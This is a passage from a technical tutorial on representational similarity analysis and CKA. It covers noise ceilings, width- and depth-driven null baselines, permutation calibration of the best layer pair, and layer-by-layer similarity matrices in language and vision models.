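Permutation and bootstrap tests leave the score as it is and correct the estimate of its uncertainty. Diedrichsen and colleagues change the score itself. If noise distorts the recorded response to one stimulus, all n − 1 of its distances shift together. Ordinary cosine similarity and Pearson correlation treat these shifts as n − 1 separate pieces of evidence. The whitened cosine similarity gives such shared shifts less weight:

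r = dᵀV⁻¹m / √(dᵀV⁻¹d × mᵀV⁻¹m)

Here d and m are the two lists of distances, and V describes how errors in the distances vary together. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every stimulus, V has 1 on its diagonal, 0.25 wherever two distances share a stimulus, and 0 elsewhere. Replacing V with the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine similarity. Keeping V and first subtracting each list's mean gives a whitened Pearson correlation.

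Distances that share a stimulus have correlated errors, and this dependence matters more as the stimulus set grows. With 40 stimuli, the noise that shifts all the distances together has 40 times the variance of most other patterns of noise, but the ordinary measures weight all these patterns equally.

Diedrichsen and colleagues tested how much whitening helps by simulating noisy brain data from known models and counting how often each measure picked the right model. They based the simulations on three published experiments, two on finger movements and one on pictures of objects. The whitened measures often came close to the best performance possible under the simulation's assumptions, and their advantage grew with the number of stimuli. In the group's earlier simulations, ignoring the dependence had led to 3% to 12% fewer correct choices.

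If the distances are squared Euclidean and the noise is equal and independent, the whitened cosine similarity equals linear CKA. Whitening the distances therefore gives the same score as double centering them. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend combining whitening with cross-validated distances, which removes the bias that noise introduces into CKA.

This isn't a strong argument for using CKA between two trained networks, because their activations usually contain no measurement noise. The whitened cosine similarity tends to be high for most models, often close to 1, so Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the score of a null model in which all stimuli are equally far apart.

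### The noise ceiling

A score of 0.3 between a network and a brain could mean that the network is a poor model or that the recordings are noisy. The noise ceiling separates these cases by estimating what the true model would score on the same data. Nili and colleagues give two bounds:

- **Upper bound.** Correlate each person's RDM with the average RDM of the whole group, then average the results. For Spearman, convert each RDM to ranks first. This is too high because each person's own noise is part of the average.
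- **Lower bound.** Correlate each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's. This is too low because the average of a limited number of people is still noisy.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) computes both bounds for brain responses and for people's similarity judgments. If a model reaches the ceiling, the data can't show what is still wrong with it.

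In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada and colleagues used scans of 170 people who were thinking up creative uses for everyday objects. They estimated each person's noise ceiling as the Spearman correlation between that person's RDM and the average of the others' RDMs, then divided the language models' scores by it. This correlation is a lower bound on the true ceiling, so dividing by it probably inflates the models' scores somewhat. Each person saw only about 23 objects per task, or roughly 250 pairs, so the individual ceilings are likely to be noisy.

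The results show why a difference between two medians needs a significance test. With last-token vectors, the median alignment in one brain network was 0.44 for the creative task and 0.34 for a task about the objects' physical properties. But only 12 of the 24 models scored higher on the creative task, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.46).

Dividing by a ceiling can also hide a decline in the score. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) describes models trained with an extra objective that rewarded similarity between people's representations. As the weight on this objective rose from 0 to 30, the average RSA score fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The ceiling fell further, by 0.074, so the gap between them shrank by 0.057, which could be mistaken for progress. The paper warns that a ratio misleads in the same way if the ceiling falls faster than the score. Researchers should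 report the raw score and the ceiling along with any ratio.

The estimated noise ceiling can be wrong. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) found that common estimators underestimate the ceiling in different settings. They studied models that predict each voxel or electrode and did not cover RSA, but their results are a reason for caution about any score close to its ceiling.

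When both systems are noisy, *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) divides the score by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the systems' reliabilities. Each reliability is the RSA score between two halves of a system's own recordings. If two brains have a score of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the corrected score is 0.30/√0.4 = 0.47. A deterministic network has a reliability of 1, so when comparing it with a brain, only the brain's reliability would affect the correction.

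### What to use between deterministic networks

The agreement between copies of one network trained from different random starts is a better reference for a score than the noise ceiling. Without measurement noise, the ceiling between two networks is 1, and no one expects two different networks to match perfectly. If copies of network A score 0.80 with each other, a score of 0.75 between A and B means that B is almost as close to A as a retrained A would be.

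*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) trained ten copies of a GPT-style model on each of three objectives. For each objective, it correlated the RDMs of all 45 pairs of copies at each layer. These 45 scores aren't independent either, because each copy appears in nine of them. The paper accounts for this, but computing a standard error as if the 45 scores were independent would repeat the original mistake, this time with pairs of copies.

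The copies of a network used to set a reference score should reflect the randomness of training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) broke each model's representation down into simpler dimensions with an algorithm that has a random starting point. It ran the algorithm five times on each trained model and used the agreement between runs, with a median of 0.84, as an upper bound on the agreement between models. The paper acknowledges that retraining the models would probably lower this bound. The study didn't use RSA, but an RSA reference that leaves out the randomness of training would also be too high.

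Retraining a large language model just to measure this is usually too expensive. Smaller models trained several times, such as the GPT-2 and Pythia copies, can give a rough idea, though it's unclear how well the figure carries over to larger ones. Two cheaper checks use a single copy of each network:

- **Halves of the stimuli.** Compute the score between the two networks separately on each half. A large difference means that the score depends heavily on which stimuli are in the set.
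- **Halves of the units.** Build one RDM from half of a layer's units and another from the rest, then correlate them. *Geometric Stability* uses such splits to test whether the same arrangement of stimuli can be recovered from different parts of a layer. A low value may mean that a few dominant units determine the distances.

Neither check is a ceiling. A score can be stable across stimuli and units but change a lot when someone retrains the network.

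### How many stimuli are enough

The required number depends on the purpose. Twenty stimuli meet the minimum for Nili and colleagues' permutation test, and about 40 make the bootstrap accurate. Neither number guarantees a precise score. For two unrelated networks with random Gaussian activations, compared by Pearson correlation of squared Euclidean distances, chance produces the following spread:

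| Stimuli | Pairs | Standard deviation if pairs were independent | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.073 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 780 | 0.036 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.0014 | 0.016 |

The score's spread is close to 1/(2√n), where n is the number of stimuli. Halving it therefore requires four times as many stimuli, even though that gives about 16 times as many stimulus pairs.

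A score of 0.15 could easily arise by chance with 40 stimuli, but with 1,000 it would be more than nine standard deviations above zero. These figures are based on the spread of scores between unrelated networks, so the error around a high score has to be estimated with the bootstrap. *Shared representations in brains and models* found that scores were more stable in brain areas where people's representations matched more strongly, regardless of the area's size. Weak matches are therefore likely to need the most stimuli.

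For comparisons between networks, 1,000 stimuli is a sensible default. Running a network on more sentences is easy compared with scanning a person's brain for more hours, and the half a million pairs that 1,000 stimuli produce are easy to handle. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) samples 1,000 activation vectors from each network, computes the RSA score, and averages over ten such samples. Reporting the spread of the ten scores too would take almost no extra work.

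The stimuli also need to be varied. A thousand sentences from 20 articles contain much less independent information than a thousand from separate sources, because sentences from one article share a topic and style. When many sentences come from the same article, the bootstrap should resample whole articles, and 20 articles may be too few for a reliable standard error.

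## Whether width and depth still affect the score

Scores for networks of different widths may not be comparable, even though every network that processes the same 1,000 sentences gets a 1,000 × 1,000 RDM. To interpret a score, we need to know the null baseline, which is the average score that a measure gives to two unrelated representations. If the baseline were 0.5 for wide networks and 0.1 for narrow ones, a score of 0.5 would be average for unrelated wide networks but above average for unrelated narrow ones.

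RSA's null baseline is zero at every width, as long as the researcher leaves out the diagonal of the RDM. Depth can still raise the score, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers to choose from. Both width and depth affect ordinary CKA scores, and the source of the width effect is easiest to see there.

### Why ordinary CKA rises with width

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the null baseline of ordinary CKA is O(d/n), so it grows in proportion to the width d divided by the number of stimuli n. A rough calculation explains why. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between two tables of inner products. Suppose both networks have d units with independent Gaussian activations of variance 1.

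1. Each diagonal entry is a stimulus's inner product with itself, which is its squared length. This is close to d in both networks.
2. The other entries scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of √d, and those of one network are unrelated to those of the other.
3. Now multiply matching entries and add up the products. The off-diagonal products cancel on average, and the n diagonal ones add up to about nd².
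4. The sum of squares for each table is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from everything else.
5. The cosine similarity is therefore about nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d/(d + n).

The baseline comes entirely from the diagonal of the similarity matrices. Every stimulus resembles itself in every network, and ordinary CKA counts this as agreement. When the width d is much smaller than the number of stimuli n, the baseline is close to d/n.

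Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation that also covers unequal widths d₁ and d₂:

baseline ≈ √[ d₁/(d₁ + n + 1) × d₂/(d₂ + n + 1) ]

For layers of 768 and 4,096 units, it gives:

| Widths | 100 stimuli | 1,000 stimuli | 10,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 and 768 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
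| 768 and 4,096 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

With 1,000 sentences, two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score 0.80.

These figures are a worst case, because they assume that activity spreads evenly over all the units. If it doesn't, the same calculation works with d replaced by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along a layer's principal directions. This ratio equals d if all directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. A layer like GPT-2's, which Parupudi estimated to use only about two of its 768 dimensions, would have a baseline of about 0.002 with 1,000 sentences.

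Width matters in some real networks. Gröger and colleagues compared image models within two families, using the same 1,024 images for every model. The models in each family differed in width but shared a training method and data. The CKA score needed to count as better than chance rose with the combined width of the two layers, with a correlation of 0.88.

Having few stimuli relative to width also inflates the score when two networks are related. Suppose each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other and the two correlate at 0.5. With unlimited stimuli, linear CKA would be 0.5² = 0.25. With d = 1,000 units and n = 100 stimuli, the calculation above gives (d + 0.25n)/(d + n) = 0.93, compared with 0.91 for unrelated networks. Gröger and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of stimuli, the score in this example approaches 1 as the width grows.

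RSA gives the right answer in the same example. By the earlier proof about squared distances, the Pearson correlation between the two RDMs is about 0.25 whether the layers have 10 units or 10,000.

### Why RSA's baseline is zero

The proof uses only the random relabeling from the permutation test. Let a and b be the off-diagonal entries of the two RDMs, with means ā and b̄, and let m = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of stimulus pairs.

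1. Relabel the second network's stimuli at random. Any given pair, such as cat and dog, is now equally likely to line up with each of the m pairs in the second RDM.
2. The expected value of its new partner is therefore b̄, and the expected sum of products is Σab̄ = māb̄.
3. To get the covariance, we subtract māb̄ from the sum of products and divide by m. The expected covariance is zero.
4. Relabeling only changes the order of the second list, so both standard deviations stay the same. The expected correlation is therefore also zero.

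This proof doesn't depend on width or on how the activations are distributed. It works for any distance measure, and for ranks as well as raw distances. The entries don't need to be independent either, because dependence between them makes chance scores more variable but leaves the average at zero.

The earlier four-stimulus example confirms it. Of the 24 possible relabelings of model B, the 8 that keep the animals paired and the vehicles paired have an average Spearman score of 0.686 with model A. The other 16 average −0.343, so the average over all 24 is exactly zero.

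In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA likewise stayed near zero and did not drift with width. Their paper isn't entirely consistent about this. In the main text they attribute CKA's width problem to geometric measures in general, and they exempt RSA only in an appendix. In another appendix they describe RSA as mildly inflated, by less than 0.1. Since the average is exactly zero, those values are more likely to be chance scatter than a nonzero baseline.

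Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* for two measures based on the order of distances. The first is how often two networks agree on whether stimulus A is closer to B than to C. The second is how often they agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D, and it is closely related to Kendall's tau. For unrelated networks with no tied distances, both measures average ½ at any width and with any number of stimuli. In simulations with random points, CKA and two variants of CCA covered nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 as the width and the number of points changed, while the order-based measures stayed near ½.

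Soares and colleagues' example with real networks is less convincing. They compared image and text vectors in three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CKA was lower for the large version than for the medium one, although the large version is more accurate. They link the drop to an increase in width from 512 to 768, but extra width raises CKA's baseline, so the baseline can't explain a drop.

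### What happens if the diagonal stays in

RSA loses this protection if the researcher correlates the whole square tables, including the zeros on the diagonal. This is an easy mistake because a single command flattens the whole matrix. Relabeling moves diagonal entries only to other diagonal positions, so the zeros in the two tables always line up.

Let s be the standard deviation of a network's off-diagonal distances, and let c = s/ā be their relative spread. The diagonal makes up 1/n of the table.

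1. After relabeling, the off-diagonal entries contribute nothing to the covariance on average. The gap between the zeros and everything else contributes (1/n)(1 − 1/n)āb̄.
2. The variance of all the entries in the first table is (1 − 1/n)(s² + ā²/n), and the second table has the same formula with its own mean and spread.
3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

baseline = 1/√[(1 + nc₁²)(1 + nc₂²)]

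where c₁ and c₂ are the relative spreads for the two networks.

For models A and B, n = 4, c₁² = 0.232 and c₂² = 0.267, so the formula gives an average Pearson score of 0.50 over all 24 relabelings when the diagonal is included. The average is 0 when the diagonal is excluded.

This baseline rises as the distances bunch more tightly together, as they do in wide layers. The earlier variance formula gives c² = 1/(d − 1) for correlation distances between independent Gaussian vectors. If both layers have width d, the baseline is (d − 1)/(d − 1 + n), or nearly d/(n + d). With 1,000 units per layer and 100 stimuli, two unrelated networks would score 0.91 on average.

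Murphy and colleagues' approximation for ordinary CKA also gives 0.91 in this case, which is a check on the derivation. The values match because correlation distance is 1 minus an inner product between standardized vectors, so an RDM that keeps its diagonal has the same flaw as CKA's table.

Spearman's correlation reduces the effect of the zeros, because they take the lowest ranks however large the gap between them and the other values. With p = 1/n, the formula from the earlier example about sentence topics gives a baseline of about 3p(1 − p), or roughly 3/n, which is 0.03 for 100 stimuli.

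Some researchers might take the upper triangle and accidentally include the diagonal. That makes the zeros a larger share of the entries, 2/(n + 1) instead of 1/n, and the baselines rise accordingly:

| Entries compared (100 stimuli, 1,000 units) | Pearson baseline | Spearman baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Upper triangle without the diagonal | 0 | 0 |
| Whole square table | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Upper triangle with the diagonal | 0.95 | 0.06 |

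Distances usually vary more in real layers than in random ones, so real layers should have lower baselines. If the distances had a relative spread of 0.2 in both networks, the Pearson baseline for the whole table would be 0.20 with 100 stimuli and 0.02 with 1,000.

Neuroscientists have had this problem too. *Avoiding illusory effects in representational similarity analysis* (2017) shows by simulation that diagonal values can create convincing correlations between unrelated data sets. It also suggests that this effect may have affected a 2016 study of how low-level image properties shape responses in visual cortex.

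### Debiased CKA

CKA has a similar fix, called debiased (or unbiased) CKA, which sets the diagonals of both tables to zero before comparing them. It also adjusts the centering, because the averages that ordinary centering subtracts include the diagonal. The result can be slightly negative, which is necessary for the scores of unrelated networks to average zero.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 stimuli and 1,024 units with other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 units. By their approximation, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

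They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at pictures. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain's response to a different one. With magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head, ordinary CKA was the same before and after shuffling. With fMRI, it was only slightly higher for the correct pairing. Debiased CKA was near zero for all the shuffled data, and for the correct pairing it showed a small match with fMRI and none with MEG. Without the shuffled control, ordinary CKA would have suggested a good match in both cases.

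Researchers who report CKA next to RSA should therefore use the debiased version, as Wang and colleagues did, and say so. Otherwise the two measures could disagree just because standard CKA includes the diagonal and RSA does not.

### Where width still matters

Width can affect RSA even when the null baseline is zero, because it can change how similar two networks really are. For example, an untrained linear layer with d units and independent Gaussian weights roughly preserves the distances between inputs whose features are independent and have equal variance. The random error is about √(2/d) of each squared distance, or 45% for 10 units and 5% for 768, so the layer's distances approach those of the inputs as it gets wider.

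Two such layers with different random weights will therefore also resemble each other. The Pearson correlation between their squared distances is about d/(d + k), where d is the number of units in each layer and k is the number of input features. With 100 input features, it is 0.09 for 10 units, 0.50 for 100 and 0.88 for 768. The resemblance is real even though neither network has learned anything, so shuffling the stimuli won't remove it.

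In a related test, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks. They report that CKA stayed at zero after correction for chance, and they treat the rise in the uncorrected score as an artifact of width. By the calculation above, the corrected score should stay at zero only if the inputs have far more dimensions than the layers. Otherwise, part of the rise would be genuine.

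It may also be tempting to equalize the widths by keeping a random 768 of the wider layer's 4,096 units. This isn't necessary, and it can lower the score. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, worked out the effect for debiased CKA. If a researcher samples Q units from a population with participation ratio γ, the score shrinks by a factor of about

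1/√(1 + (γ − 1)/Q)

and by a second such factor if the other population is also a sample. With γ = 300 and 200 units from each population, two perfectly matched systems would score 0.40. Cutting one layer to 768 units when γ = 100 would cost only about 6%. Their result is about CKA, but a random subset of units also gives a noisier RDM, so RSA should have the same problem. It matters most for brain recordings, which capture a tiny share of the neurons.

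### Picking the best of many layer pairs

Depth affects the RSA score when researchers compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. They often do this because they don't know which layers correspond. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 layer pairs. Even if the networks are unrelated, some of these pairs will score above zero by chance, and the researchers will report the highest score.

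If chance scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and high scores are no more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the expected maximum over M layer pairs is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where C is a constant. Gröger and colleagues prove this without assuming that the pairs are independent. For RSA, μ is zero but σ isn't, so the bound still grows with M.

The table illustrates this with the chance spreads given earlier for random Gaussian activations, 0.05 with 100 stimuli and 0.016 with 1,000. It treats all layer pairs as independent.

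| Layers in each network | Layer pairs | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | With 100 stimuli | With 1,000 stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 144 | 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 3.2 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 3.7 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Neighboring layers usually have similar representations, so a search over real layers is equivalent to fewer independent tries and should inflate the score less. The inflation hardly matters for two language models with a score of 0.8, but it could account for a large part of a score of 0.1 between a language model and an image model, especially with only 100 stimuli.

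The effect is worse for ordinary CKA, because choosing the maximum adds to a baseline that is already above zero. Larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, so the two effects increase together.

### Calibrating the maximum

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a version of the permutation test that repeats the search for the best layers. For RSA, the steps are:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and record the highest, T.
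2. Draw one random reordering of the stimuli and apply it to every layer of the second network.
3. Compute all the scores again and record the new highest one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. Put T and the shuffled maxima in order from lowest to highest, and find the value τ that is 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles, τ is the 191st of the 201 values.
6. The calibrated score is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

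For example, a raw score of 0.30 with τ = 0.05 becomes 0.25/0.95 = 0.26, while a perfect score stays at 1. The p-value comes from the rank of T among the 201 values, as in the ordinary permutation test.

All the layers must share one shuffle because they belong to the same network. If layers 10 and 11 are nearly identical, they should stay nearly identical after shuffling. Shuffling them separately would make them count as two independent tries and set τ too high.

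The order of calibrating and taking the maximum also matters. Gröger and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated networks with between 2 and 128 layers. When they calibrated each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, the result still rose with depth. It stayed flat only when they calibrated the maximum itself. For the same reason, the shuffled runs should also repeat any other choice that a researcher makes by looking at the scores, such as how to average tokens or which distance to use.

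In their tests, τ stabilized after about 50 shuffles and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200. Shuffling takes little compute for RSA, because the researcher can build and rank each RDM once, then only reorder its rows and columns. Choosing the best layer pair on half of the stimuli and scoring it on the other half would also avoid the inflation, though it leaves fewer stimuli for the final score.

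A calibrated score measures how far the result exceeds a fairly high chance score, rather than estimating similarity directly, so a weak but real match can come out as zero. Researchers should therefore report the raw score too. A comparison between two layers chosen in advance doesn't need this correction, and the ordinary permutation test is enough.

### Do vision and language models converge?

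The correction has changed the answer to the prominent question of whether networks become more alike as they grow more capable. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that they do, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and argued that the networks are converging on a shared model of the world behind their data. Part of their evidence was that better language models had representations more like those of image models, but the better language models were also wider and deeper.

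Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 image models, which make 204 pairs. The image models received 1,024 images from Wikipedia, and the language models received their captions. The widest layers had about eight times as many units as there were images. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues had done. They then correlated these scores with the language models' ranking by capability.

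| Measure | Correlation with capability, before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs matched better than chance on both kinds of measure, so the image and language models share some structure. After calibration, the evidence that CKA rises with capability weakened. Nearest-neighbor overlap still rose with capability, which makes sense because its null baseline is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 here, regardless of width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which stimuli are neighbors, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

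They say the trend in the global measures largely disappears, which fits unbiased CKA better than linear CKA, whose correlation of 0.45 is still about half the original. The result also depends on which models are compared. On the smaller set of 48 pairs, the correlation for linear CKA fell from 0.92 to 0.31.

RSA is missing from this table, although Gröger and colleagues included it in their simulations, so these results don't show whether it would follow CKA or the nearest-neighbor measures. Including it would have been useful because RSA compares all pairs of stimuli, as CKA does, but has no width baseline to remove. With 1,024 stimuli, choosing the best layers should add only about 0.05 to RSA scores under the assumptions above, so a much larger rise with capability would be hard to explain as chance.

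### Is the agreement only local?

The evidence that networks don't share distances is weaker than the evidence that they share neighbors. It comes from a version of CKA that converts each distance D into a similarity of exp(−D²/2σ²). With σ = 0.1, Gröger and colleagues found raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores near 0. But at that setting, two stimuli at a distance of 1 have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, effectively zero. If most distances are that large, each network's similarity matrix is close to zero everywhere except the diagonal, so any two networks will appear to match perfectly before calibration and not at all afterwards. The scores would then be little evidence of whether the networks' distances agree.

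*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested distances more directly. It used the same 204 pairs and the same calibration, but gave two networks less credit for a shared neighbor the more its distance differed between them. A mild penalty left 86% of the average calibrated score, and a stricter one left 39%. The scores had to fall because the penalty can only lower them, but their rise with capability also flattened, which is more telling.

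You et al. also argue that the networks converge globally, not only locally. For each network, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the stimuli, and counted the links that two networks had in common. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration, and it correlated at 0.968 with nearest-neighbor overlap. However, if no distances tie, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each stimulus to its nearest neighbor, and these make up at least half of its links. The two measures were therefore bound to be related, and the tree provides little information about stimuli that are far apart.

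RSA has been grouped with the measures that depend on the sizes of distances. That is true of RSA with Pearson correlation, but RSA with Spearman correlation falls between the categories because it covers all the pairs without requiring the distances to match. Testing the Spearman version would be a natural next step.

### Captions and the number of stimuli

The nearest-neighbor result also depends on the stimuli. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models, including newer ones, with a recent image model. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often uninformative, nearest-neighbor overlap had a correlation of 0.46 with the language models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, both before and after calibration. After a language model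 cut these captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

The results also suggest that the match doesn't depend on the full width of the layers. The original language-model layers had between 1,536 and 5,120 units, but after the vectors were reduced to their main directions of variation, about 100 dimensions were enough to capture most of the agreement on the Wikipedia data.

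The number of stimuli affects the score even when the score expected by chance is close to zero. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the set from 1,024 stimuli to millions and measured the overlap between each stimulus's k nearest neighbors in image and language models. The overlap fell when k stayed small and fixed, but was stable when k was always 1% of the set. Chance can't explain much of the fall, since the chance score was only about 0.01 with 1,024 stimuli. A stimulus's ten nearest neighbors among millions are much more similar to it than its ten nearest among 1,024, so a high overlap requires the networks to match on finer distinctions.

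Calibration doesn't correct for noise in the captions either. A caption leaves out much of what is in an image, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene. This consistency changes with model size. Correcting for these differences changed the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trends with scale, so part of an apparent trend in similarity may come from how consistently each model represents the captions.

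## Comparing layers within and between networks

A table of similarity scores for every pair of layers shows which layers of two networks correspond. Reporting only the best-matching pair leaves out nearly all the scores computed to find it. A similar table comparing a single network's layers with each other shows where its representation changes most.

### Building the layer-by-layer matrix

Suppose we want to compare a 32-layer network with an 80-layer one, using 1,000 stimuli.

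1. Run the stimuli through both networks and build one RDM per layer, 112 in all.
2. Rank the 499,500 entries in the upper triangle of each RDM.
3. Correlate each of the first network's 32 lists of ranks with each of the second network's 80.

This gives a 32-by-80 matrix of 2,560 RSA scores. Each score requires comparing 499,500 pairs of entries, so the whole matrix takes about 1.3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Building the RDMs takes longer. For a layer of 4,096 units, a single RDM needs about 2 billion multiplications, more than all 2,560 comparisons together.

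A network's layers can also be compared with each other. The matrix is then symmetric with 1s on its diagonal, so a 32-layer network has 496 pairs of different layers to compare.

### Bands, blocks and shifts

A band of high scores running from the first layers of both networks to the last means the networks form similar representations in the same order. If the band is straight, layers match at the same relative depth, so layer 8 of 32 matches layer 20 of 80. If it bends, one network forms some of these representations at an earlier relative depth than the other. A block of high scores means the representation barely changes over several layers in a row.

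Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, used 2,048 web texts to build a matrix of layer similarities for every pair of 24 open language models. They measured similarity by the overlap between each text's 10 nearest neighbors in the two layers, rather than by RSA. A layer can be more similar to a layer of another company's model than to a later layer of its own model. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of the 10 nearest neighbors. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared 6, while Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none.

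Matching layers were usually at similar relative depths, but not always. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the first match in the example pairs a layer 31% of the way through one model with a layer 48% of the way through the other. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to only a few in the smaller one, and the late layers were all fairly similar. They suggest that models of any size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, while small models can compress the more abstract work in the middle.

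To test for a band, they compared the average score on the diagonal with the average elsewhere. A rectangular matrix has no single diagonal, so they used all the cells from the diagonal that starts in one corner through the diagonal that ends in the opposite corner. The average in this region was higher for every pair of models (p ≤ 0.005 after accounting for dependence between nearby cells). But in an 80 × 32 matrix the region contains 61% of the cells (1,568 of 2,560), so the test provides little information about how precisely the layers match.

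The pattern also depends on the stimuli. The original and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B matched at every depth on web text, but their late layers matched much less well on prompts containing instructions.

Whether layers appear to form blocks can depend on the similarity measure. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) compared the layers of BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. RSA and CKA showed only gradual change across layers, but Gromov–Wasserstein distance showed distinct blocks. This measure compares distances without assuming which stimuli correspond. The blocks were much the same in three copies of the model trained from different random starts. A smooth RSA matrix is therefore weak evidence that a network has no distinct stages.

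### Why neighboring transformer layers score high

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the residual stream, so hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ, where hₗ is the stream after layer l and fₗ is that layer's update. The streams after layers 31 and 32 share the first 31 updates and differ only by f₃₂, so their similarity score will almost certainly be high.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out what scores this running sum would produce by itself. Suppose the stream starts at zero and the updates are unrelated to one another but share the same covariance matrix Σ. For layers i and j, with i < j:

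1. The covariance matrix of the stream is iΣ after layer i and jΣ after layer j.
2. The covariance between the two layers is iΣ, because they share only the first i updates.
3. Linear CKA is therefore ‖iΣ‖² / (‖iΣ‖ ‖jΣ‖) = i/j.

The baseline is 0.97 for layers 31 and 32, 0.50 for layers 16 and 32, and 0.03 for layers 1 and 32. RSA with squared Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation has the same baseline if the updates are Gaussian. This is because each coordinate has a correlation of √(i/j) between layers i and j, and by the earlier proof the correlation between squared distances is the square of that, i/j.

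Gahtan and colleagues measured CKA between the layers of 16 language models on 10,000 passages of web text. They summarized each model by its "effective depth", which equals 1 divided by the average of the layer-by-layer CKA matrix, including the diagonal. For L layers, the baseline for that average is (L + 1)/(2L), or just over a half. The table shows the averages for six of the models, calculated from their effective depths.

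| Model | Layers | Neighboring layers: baseline | Measured | Whole matrix: baseline | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

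A score of 0.96 between neighboring layers of Llama is only 0.06 above what unrelated updates would give. In 15 of the 16 models, the average for the whole matrix was above the baseline, mainly because the updates were correlated with one another. Gemma-3-12b was the exception, apparently because of unusually large activations. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled each token's vector to length 1 before averaging, Gemma's average rose from 0.43 to about 0.78.

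The i/j baseline is idealized, so it helps to compute the same matrix for the network with random weights. By the same conversion, the average fell from about 0.89 with random weights to 0.68 after training for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 0.66 to 0.93 for Qwen3.5-2B. Gahtan and colleagues divide effective depth by the number of layers, which makes these differences look tiny, and they describe the effect of training as modest.

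Another option is to compare the updates that layers add to the stream. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between different layers' updates. In two of the four models it shows, neighboring layers tended to write opposing vectors through the first two-thirds of the network, so each partly cancelled the one before. RSA could miss this even when applied to the updates, because reversing every vector leaves all the distances unchanged. Cosine similarity can detect it because all the layers write to the same units.

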